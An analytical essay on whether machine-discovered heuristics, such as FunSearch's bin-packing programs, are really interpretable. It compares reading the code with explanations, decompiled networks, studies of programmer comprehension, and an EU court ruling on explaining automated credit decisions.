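FunSearch's cycle of proposing and scoring programs favours readable code in several ways. The language model learned from code that people wrote, so it tends to write similar code. People supply the rest of the program, so a reader has only one new function to study. When several stored programs have identical scores, FunSearch tends to show the model the shorter ones.

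In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models alter a small program 300 times in a row, without selecting among the results. In 87% of the runs, more than 93% of the alterations produced a structure that had already appeared. An older method, which replaces random pieces of a program, did not converge in this way. Such repetition probably makes code easier to recognize, but it narrows the search. FunSearch counters it by keeping several separate populations of programs. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a good program in one of the surviving populations.

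The best evidence that people can learn from this code comes from pure mathematics. Romera-Paredes and colleagues looked for large sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. A constant describes how fast the largest such sets grow with the number of dimensions. Mathematicians knew it was at least 2.2180, and a FunSearch program raised this lower bound to 2.2184.

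The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the resulting set unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry, which made the search much smaller, and reached 2.2202. The gain is small compared with the known upper limit of 2.756, but it came from an idea that a person found in the program and could explain without referring to the code.

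### A long program with a short meaning

Herrmann and Pallez use the name c12 for the program behind the two-threshold rule. It scores each bin that has room for the item, based only on the gap the item would leave. The surrounding code then picks the bin with the highest score.

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
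| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

A reader might conclude that the program has nine levels of preference, but most of them never matter:

1. An unused bin is always available. Bins hold 150 and no item is larger than 100, so an unused bin would have a gap of at least 50 and scores 0.99.
2. A gap of 8 to 21 scores less than 0.99, so the program never chooses it.
3. A gap of 7 or less scores at least 1, so it always beats an unused bin.
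4. All gaps of 22 or more score the same, and the program settles ties by taking the bin that comes first in the list, which is the one opened earliest.

Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines of the function have no effect and can be removed, since they would matter only if the warehouse ran out of new bins.

The fourth step shows a limit of reading the function alone. The preference for older bins comes from the skeleton that people supplied, not from the code that FunSearch wrote. When several scores are equal, a standard command in the skeleton returns the first. Someone who read only the table of scores would know which bins tie but not which one the program takes.

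### Short programs with hidden rules

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also published a program for the same mix of items that they describe as simple. It has two lines of arithmetic. With *s* for the size of the item and *b* for the space in a bin before the item goes in, it computes

penalty = 1.56*b* − *s* − 4 ln *b* + 0.16

If the penalty is greater than *s*, the program replaces it with 0.56*s*. It then picks the bin with the lowest penalty.

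The formula shows no thresholds, but calculating the penalties for an item of 60 reveals two. An unused bin has a penalty of 33.6. An open bin has a lower penalty only if the item would leave a gap of 10 or less. A gap of 29 or more gives exactly 33.6, and the program breaks the tie by choosing the earliest-opened of those bins. It therefore opens a new bin if every open bin would be left with a gap of 11 to 28. This is the same two-threshold strategy, but the thresholds change with the size of the item. For an item of 20, the program avoids gaps of 9 to 14. The formula is much shorter than c12, but its strategy is harder to see.

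With c14, the program that FunSearch found for a different mix of items, algebra is not enough. The bins hold 100, and about four-fifths of the items are between 20 and 60. With *c* for the capacity of a bin, the program works as follows:

1. Give each bin with room for the item the score (*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³.
2. Make the score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly.
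3. From the score of every bin except the first, subtract the score of the bin before it in the list.

The program then picks the bin with the highest score. Without the third step, it would be easy to describe. It would use a bin that the item fills exactly and otherwise almost always open a new one. The third step makes a bin's score depend on its neighbour, which has no obvious connection with how well the item fits.

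Suppose an item of 50 arrives while two bins are open, one with 60 units left and one with 75. The final scores depend on which bin was opened first:

| Space left, in order of opening | First bin | Second bin | Next unused bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, then 75 | −33.5 | 18.7 | 10.7 | The bin with 75 left |
| 75, then 60 | −14.8 | −18.7 | 29.4 | A new bin |

The item and the free space are the same in both rows, but the program puts the item in an open bin in one row and starts a new bin in the other. A person can calculate all of this by hand and still have no idea what purpose these choices serve.

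Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the overall behaviour from the code either, so they ran experiments, and they report only the successful ones. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each placement with that of WorstFit, a heuristic that puts every item into the emptiest open bin. When both used an open bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit did not, mostly in cases where WorstFit would have left a gap of less than about 20.

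This gave them a plain-language version of c14. If an item fills a bin exactly, it goes in that bin. Otherwise it goes in the emptiest open bin, provided that would leave a gap of more than about 20. If there is no such bin, it goes in a new one. The threshold, which they also give as 21, isn't written in the program, whose code contains no number larger than 3. Their version is only approximate. In the example above, it picks the bin with 75 units left in both rows, which is correct only for the first.

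Herrmann and Pallez conclude that their analysis was no different from studying a black box. This seems slightly too strong, because they got a hypothesis from reading the code, though not the threshold. They noticed that nearly empty bins tend to score well, so they compared c14 with WorstFit.

### A comment that reverses the meaning

Programmers use names and comments to tell readers what code is for. In a later search method called Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a language model writes an idea in ordinary words along with each program. EoH's best program for the same mix as c14 has a comment on almost every step.

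One line adds 0.8 to a bin's score if the gap would be more than three times the size of the item, and 0.3 otherwise. The line is labelled "to penalize large bins" in a comment, but the program picks the highest score, so the line favours bins with a lot of room. For an item of 20, an unused bin scores 2.59 and an open bin with 40 units left scores 2.54, so the program opens a new bin. If the line added 0.3 in both cases, the unused bin would score 2.09 and the item would go into the open one.

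A reader who trusted the comment would predict the wrong bin. Herrmann and Pallez do not discuss the comment, but they find the program hard to explain. Unlike c14, it scores each bin independently of its neighbours, and they still find it hard. The example FunSearch program in the *Nature* article also has comments, but the researchers added them by hand, so they record what people had already understood.

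### How much credit the code deserves

Herrmann and Pallez found the same principle in c12 and c14 and turned it into a general rule with adjustable thresholds. The rule can use any standard heuristic to choose among the roomy bins.

| Mix of items | Best thresholds | Choice among roomy bins | Fewer bins than BestFit | Fewer bins than FunSearch's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20 to 100, equally likely | 5 and 24 | Earliest opened | 2.71% | 0.71% (c12) |
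| The mix for c14 | 1 and 21 | Emptiest | 3.39% | 0.12% (c14) |

On the second mix, the new rule also beats the EoH program by 0.15%. These margins are small, and the one over c14 would hardly matter in a warehouse. The larger gain is that people can state the rule in three steps and adjust it. Many other pairs of thresholds did about as well. Finding the best pairs took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed about a million samples from a language model.

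The comparison of effort unfairly favors Herrmann and Pallez, because they already had FunSearch's programs to study. They concede that knowing that a rule better than BestFit existed may have helped them find theirs. They also accept that their work resembles the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed, in which researchers examine a program and pick out useful features.

The *Nature* article had even described the central idea, noting that several of its programs use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids small gaps that are unlikely ever to be filled. Herrmann and Pallez added the exact thresholds and the conditions under which the idea helps. The original claim of interpretability therefore holds up fairly well for c12, but it fails for c14.

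Herrmann and Pallez propose testing interpretability by asking whether someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat BestFit. They base this test on Kim and colleagues' definition, under which a method is interpretable if users can predict its results. But predicting where an item will go is different from predicting how many bins a whole sequence will need, which can be hard even for BestFit. The test is a reasonable measure of whether people understand why a heuristic works, but it is too strict as a measure of whether they can predict its choices.

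Herrmann and Pallez also looked for signs that other researchers had learned from the programs. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the *Nature* article, and 91 of these mentioned bin packing. They found none that built on the programs. This is weak evidence that the programs are hard to understand, since other researchers may not have been interested in the two mixes of items, as Herrmann and Pallez suspect.

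### Seeing from the text where a program will fail

A reader who understands a program should be able to predict where it will stop working. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) provides a way to check such predictions. It tested five machine-made heuristics and five traditional ones on 6,064 packing problems from 12 collections, most of them unlike the problems used in training.

BestFit came first overall and c12 second. The code of c12 suggests why it did well. In nine of the collections, the bins have a capacity of 1,000 or more, so few placements leave a gap of 21 or less. c12 then puts nearly every item into the earliest-opened bin with room, as an old heuristic called FirstFit does. The thresholds that FunSearch discovered probably contributed little to c12's good results on these collections.

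c14 came last on every collection. On average it used 113% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.85% for BestFit, and it matched the best result on only one of the 6,064 problems. On the kind of problem it was evolved for, it is excellent. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that with 100,000 items it used only 0.03% more bins than the minimum, while BestFit used 3.79% more. Nothing in its few lines obviously warns a reader of the difference.

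Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved c12 on sequences of 120 items and said that it generalizes. It does generalize to longer sequences with the same mix of items, where its advantage over BestFit grew. But Sim and colleagues showed that most of the machine-made heuristics do not carry over to different mixes.

Sim and colleagues also adjusted the numbers in the programs, but this changed the average results by 2.5% at most. But they made the adjustments on the original kind of problem, so there was little reason to expect improvement elsewhere. Herrmann and Pallez instead chose new thresholds for each mix, and their rule then beat BestFit, c12 and c14 on all the mixes they tried. They did not retune the FunSearch programs, which gave their own rule an advantage. They say their rule would be just as specialized if its thresholds were fixed. Its benefit is that a person who knows what the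 thresholds are for can see which numbers to change.

### What programmers take in when AI writes the code

Herrmann and Pallez are specialists who studied a few lines closely. Recent experiments have measured how well programmers understand AI-written code after ordinary work. None of these experiments used learned heuristics, so they are only indirect evidence about c12 and c14.

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues separate the readability of code from a person's ability to explain and recall it. They gave 69 students, researchers and professional developers two programming tasks each, one with AI tools and one without. A language model then wrote questions about the code each person had produced. With AI, participants completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median share of correct answers was 87.5%, compared with 100% without it. Some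 of this difference could arise because participants who completed more had more code to answer questions about.

According to RDEL's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a newsletter summary, the loss in comprehension was statistically significant for open questions, such as why the person had implemented something in a certain way, but not for questions about where the code did something. If so, AI help mainly weakened people's understanding of the reasons behind their code, and had less effect on their ability to locate things in it.

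In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants write one short Java method themselves and produce another with a chatbot. To test understanding, the researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and asked participants to find them. Participants found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Participants did not know in advance that their comprehension would be tested, so they had no special reason to study their code.

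In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) used a randomized trial to study what programmers learn about the tools their code uses. The 52 participants had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors and smallest for questions about reading code.

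That pattern fits the distinction between readability and understanding. People in both groups had spent time looking at working code. Those without AI had also run into more errors and had to find out what caused them. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

| What people asked the assistant to do | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
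| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Write the code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Write code and explain it at the same time | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Answer questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so those who scored better may have been more curious or more able programmers. Still, the difference between the first and fourth rows suggests that people can understand AI-written code if they ask questions about it afterwards.

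Other studies examine how people work with AI-written code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) had developers extend programs that an unknown predecessor had written with or without AI, and found no warning signs that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This could mean that the AI-generated code was harder to understand, that it had more faults, or that reviewers trusted it less.

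These results are compatible with the losses in the other experiments, because model-written code can be as easy for a newcomer to work on as human-written code and still leave its nominal author knowing less about it than if they had written it. A reader confused by c14's third step also can't ask anyone why it is there, as they often could with a human-written program, because FunSearch kept the program for its score and no person had a reason for the step.

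### Asking a language model to explain the program

Xu, Liu and Ong (2025), in *EvoSpeak*, propose using language models to explain rules that schedule work in a factory where new jobs arrive unpredictably. They evolve the rules with genetic programming, an older form of program search. Each rule is a tree of arithmetic operations on quantities such as the work queued at a machine. The best trees are often too large and deeply nested for people to follow.

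EvoSpeak uses a language model to generate new rules from good existing ones, as starting points for the search. After the search, the model translates the winning tree into a short report in plain language, which Xu and colleagues hope will make people more willing to trust and use the rule.

Trust in a report helps only if the report is right, and programmers are not good at judging this by reading. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers assessed AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. They judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Poor explanations could make the programmers less accurate and more confident. A survey showing that users find a report clear and convincing would therefore be weak evidence that it is correct.

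A better test is to have someone who has seen only the report write the rule it describes as a program, then run that program and the original on the same problems. The comparison should cover individual decisions as well as final results, because two programs can use the same number of bins while placing the items differently. c12 can be checked completely because its score depends only on the gap, and there are only 131 possible gaps. A scheduling rule that combines many quantities has far too many cases to check them all.

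When nobody can check every case, the tester has to look for cases where the report is most likely to be wrong. If the report leaves out a factor, the tester can change that factor and see whether the decision changes. If it gives a reason for the rule's success, the tester can remove the supposed cause, as Herrmann and Pallez did when they shortened the sequences and found that c12's advantage over BestFit disappeared. A report on c14 that mentioned only the item's size and the space in each bin would sound complete and agree with the program on many placements, but swapping two bins in the list would refute it.

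## How the criteria change between a model and its code

Anyone who doubts a report on c14 can read the program instead. A neural network's weights are just as complete a record of what the network computes, and anyone with a copy can read them all. But unlike most lines of code, a single weight usually has no meaning that a programmer can recognize, so people have to do different things to meet each criterion of understanding.

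| | Heuristic in a network's weights | Heuristic written as code |
|---|---|---|
| What people study | A description that someone has reconstructed | The rule itself |
| Whether an explanation can be unfaithful | Yes, even if it predicts every output | The code cannot be, but comments and summaries can |
| Running it by hand | People can usually run only the description | People can run the rule if it is short enough |
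| Predicting it | People rely on past outputs or on the description | People can also work out a case from the code |
| What "why" asks | How the network chooses, and why its choices are good | Mainly why the choices are good |
| How a mistake comes to light | Someone alters the network or finds an input that the description gets wrong | Someone compares the explanation with the code, or runs both |

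Suppose a packer follows a card that describes a trained network, but chooses a different bin from the network. Either the packer made a mistake or the card is wrong about the network, and checking the packer's arithmetic can only reveal the packer's mistake. If the card described c12, an engineer could find out which it was by comparing the card with the code.

Prediction changes less between a model and its code. Participants in a study by Popowski and colleagues learned to predict rankings by watching them, whether the scores came from a count of likes or from a language model. Code helps most with rare cases. If a packing program had an extra line that opened a new bin for every item of size 33, someone reading the code would find it at once. Someone watching the placements would see such an item about once in every 81 items and might not notice anything odd. A network could learn the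 same exception without storing it in any single weight.

The teaching criterion changes least, because Michie's test measures only whether people do better after studying an explanation. A card that misdescribes the network can still pass if the rule on it packs well.

### Does code explain itself?

One might argue that a heuristic written as code needs no further explanation:

1. The text that people read is the text that the computer runs.
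2. Reading the text reveals everything the program will do.
3. Anyone who knows everything the program will do knows why it works.

The first premise is true of most short programs. But part of a program's behaviour may come from library code that the reader never opens, such as the standard command that breaks ties for c12. A program may also call a language model, for instance to decide whether an item is fragile. The line that makes the call is easy to read, but the answer depends on the model's weights, so it can change when the model's owner updates the model, even if nobody changes the program.

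Sometimes people have only the compiled version of a program, which a computer can run but has lost most of the names and structure that helped people read it. According to *Decaf* (2026), a paper on recovering source code from compiled programs, neural networks can produce more natural-looking code than older tools, but the code may not do what the original does. The recovered code could therefore be an unfaithful explanation of the original program.

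Even where the first premise holds, it proves little, because it also holds for a network's weights, which are not self-explanatory. If code has an advantage, it must come from what people can learn by reading it.

The second premise is false in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Packing heuristics do always stop, so a reader can learn what one does in any given case by running the code, but each run reveals only that case. With ten open bins, c14 could face about 10^20 combinations of free space, and Herrmann and Pallez needed experiments to find its threshold.

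How much a reader learns also depends on how the program is written. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, published two programs that read a list of numbers and, at each step, output the sum of the last five. One stores the last five numbers and adds them up. The other has five variables, *a* to *e*, which start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. For each new number *x*, it updates all five with formulas such as

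new *d* = −*b* + *e* − *x* + 472

and then outputs 483 − *d*. If the first number is 3, *d* becomes 11 + 0 − 3 + 472 = 480, and the output is 3, as it should be. The program continues to give the right sums, but a reader would have to do a good deal of algebra to see that each number drops out after five steps.

The third premise fails even for a reader who knows every behaviour. The two-threshold rule beats BestFit on long consignments and loses to it on short ones. Its text is the same in both cases, so an explanation of why it succeeds has to mention the items as well as the text.

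### Would a rewritten network be spaghetti code?

If code is easier to understand than weights, researchers might try to rewrite an entire network as code. Some people in AI alignment worry that the result would be spaghetti code, so tangled that nobody could follow one part without following all the others. Training selects for good outputs and doesn't necessarily keep the parts of a network separate. Even a pseudocode outline of a network with human-level abilities might have more interacting parts than any team could understand.

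One reply is that researchers can shorten the first translation. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full translation had 16,201,616 lines, which would take about six months to read at one line a second. After the researchers removed every part that made little difference to the output, three lines remained, which tally the characters and favour the one with the highest count.

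The shortened program can respond differently from the network. Huang and colleagues accept a program as faithful if it gives the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

The method also found short programs only for networks that could handle longer inputs than they had trained on. All the networks had trained on inputs shorter than 50 symbols, and some could handle inputs of up to 150. For these networks, the method found programs for all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and for 9 of 14 tasks that involved following the rules of a simple artificial language.

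Huang and colleagues suggest that some networks rely on heuristics for which no short program exists. If so, the worry about spaghetti code is most serious for learned heuristics, and the reply to it works best for networks that have learned an exact algorithm. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

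Another reply is that people only have to understand the networks they build, so developers could try to train networks that are easier to translate. The experiments give this some support, at least for small networks. A network's design and even its random starting weights affected whether it could handle longer inputs, and therefore whether the researchers could find a short program.

### Programs extracted from a network

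Michaud and colleagues extracted both of their programs for adding five numbers from trained networks. Their method looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, groups the network's internal states into clusters, and searches for short formulas that describe how the network moves between them. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters. These match the four combinations of two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry, and the extracted program is ordinary column addition.

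The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed on some of the others because the network represented information as continuous quantities, which do not form clusters.

The researchers also used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the addition program is correct for any binary numbers. This proof about the program would apply to the network only if the network's states stayed close to the same four clusters on untested inputs.

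Michaud and colleagues obtained the tidy program for adding five numbers by first rewriting the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs. Although the tidy program describes the rewritten network, it is a fair account of the original's mechanism because it stores the same information as the untidy program in a different way. In the untidy program, 480 − *c* − *d* is always the latest number, and similar sums recover the previous four. An engineer who wants to alter the original network, however, also needs the conversion between the two forms.

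In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied networks that began as programs, with weights written directly by a language model instead of learned through training. GPT-6 Astra wrote one for the video game Breakout with 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Two language models each translated the weights back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

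Trained networks were harder to read. Astra located the nine holes from the weights of a network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, but wrongly concluded that the player catches a mole by stepping on it. In this version, the player has to reach the mole and then choose the action that normally does nothing.

How a heuristic was produced can matter more than whether it is stored as weights or code. The Breakout network has a simpler explanation than c14, even though c14 is written as code. But writing weights directly seems to work best when a short program can do the task. Astra's networks for recognizing handwritten digits were right only 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network.

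### Programs fitted to a network's choices

Researchers can search for a program that makes the same choices as a network instead of examining the network's internal states. *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for networks that plan routes. The two tasks were to find a short round trip through a set of cities and to plan deliveries for a vehicle with limited capacity that returns to a depot to reload. A language model wrote and revised a set of programs that each score the possible next stops, and a neural network called the router set the weight of each program at each step.

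Given the same partly finished route, the programs and router chose the same next stop as the original network 94% to 95% of the time on round trips and 85% to 87% of the time on deliveries. As a baseline for round trips, always going to the nearest unvisited city matches about 83% of the choices in good routes of that kind.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether the programs had identified features that matter to the network. For example, some programs favour isolated cities, so the researchers made a city less isolated and checked whether the preference for it weakened. The preference weakened in 71% of cases for the programs and router, and in 76% for the original network. This is evidence that the network responds to isolation or something closely related, but it doesn't show that any part of the network calculates isolation.

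On maps with 500 cities, one set of programs produced round trips 15% shorter than those of the network it imitated, which had been trained on much smaller maps. The shorter routes would be useful to a delivery company, but the programs would be a very poor guide to the network's routes on these maps because they do not contain the same rule.

The code also helped people find and repair a fault. When all the cities lay in a narrow diagonal band, the programs visited nearby cities on the way out and left none for the way back. The researchers saw that every program favoured nearby cities, so they added rules for going out along one side of the band and returning along the other. The programs' routes had been 24% longer than those of a strong conventional solver, and the change reduced this to 7%. The original network's routes were 38% longer, and adding the new rules' scores to the network's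 own reduced this only to 37%.

Simpler programs can imitate the network almost as well. When Duan and colleagues limited the complexity of each program, one set shrank from 537 statements to 51. With extra search, the smaller set's round trips were 0.58% longer than the network's, compared with 0.03% for the larger set.

A person could read all 51 statements and still not know which program will prevail at a given step, because the router is itself a neural network. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their method explains the original network's behaviour but not its internal mechanism.

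### Code from one model as an explanation of another

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, the system that found Google's scheduling heuristic, to write programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. The data came from 411 people and four language models playing 300-round games against computer opponents. For each type of player, the researchers chose the simplest program among those that predicted almost as well as the best one, judging simplicity by the operators and operands in the code.

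Each program includes a model of the opponent. The program for people tracks how often the opponent has played each move, while the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks what the opponent tends to play after each move. Against an opponent who repeats rock, paper, scissors in order, the first method finds that all three moves are equally common, while the second predicts that paper will follow rock. Wang and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why the strongest language models won more often than people.

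The programs do not settle the matter. The program for people also learns which moves have paid off after each combination of the two players' previous moves, so it could learn to beat the same opponent in another way. The researchers call their programs hypotheses that fit the data and do not claim to have found how people or language models really decide. They leave it to later work to check whether the programs correspond to calculations inside the language models.

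The program is both readable code and an explanation of a network, so both columns of the comparison apply. Running the program can show someone that they misread it, but it can't show whether Gemini plays that way. To find that out, the researchers would have to test Gemini itself, for example against a new opponent for which two equally good programs predict different moves.

### What the EU's highest court asks for

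The difference between having a rule and having an explanation of it can also matter in law. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency sent her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Viennese court that heard her case, this information made her credit look very good, contrary to the agency's assessment.

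The Viennese court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Viennese court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the law requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges ruled that handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The judges added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the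 result.

Under the ruling, therefore, counterfactual information may be sufficient, but the ability to run a formula is not. For example, the agency might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. That would help her challenge the decision, though it wouldn't tell her what would happen if her other data changed too. The judgment does not address whether the score predicts well who will pay their phone bill, so a company could comply without explaining why its heuristic works.

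The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. The Court of Justice held that, if the agency's actual assessment differed from the favourable score it sent her, she is entitled to an explanation of the difference. The duty applies however complicated the calculation is, so a company that used a neural network would also have to give a true account of it.

A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. There, an expert could run the formula on the customer's data to check the company's explanation, while the customer received an account short enough to understand and dispute.
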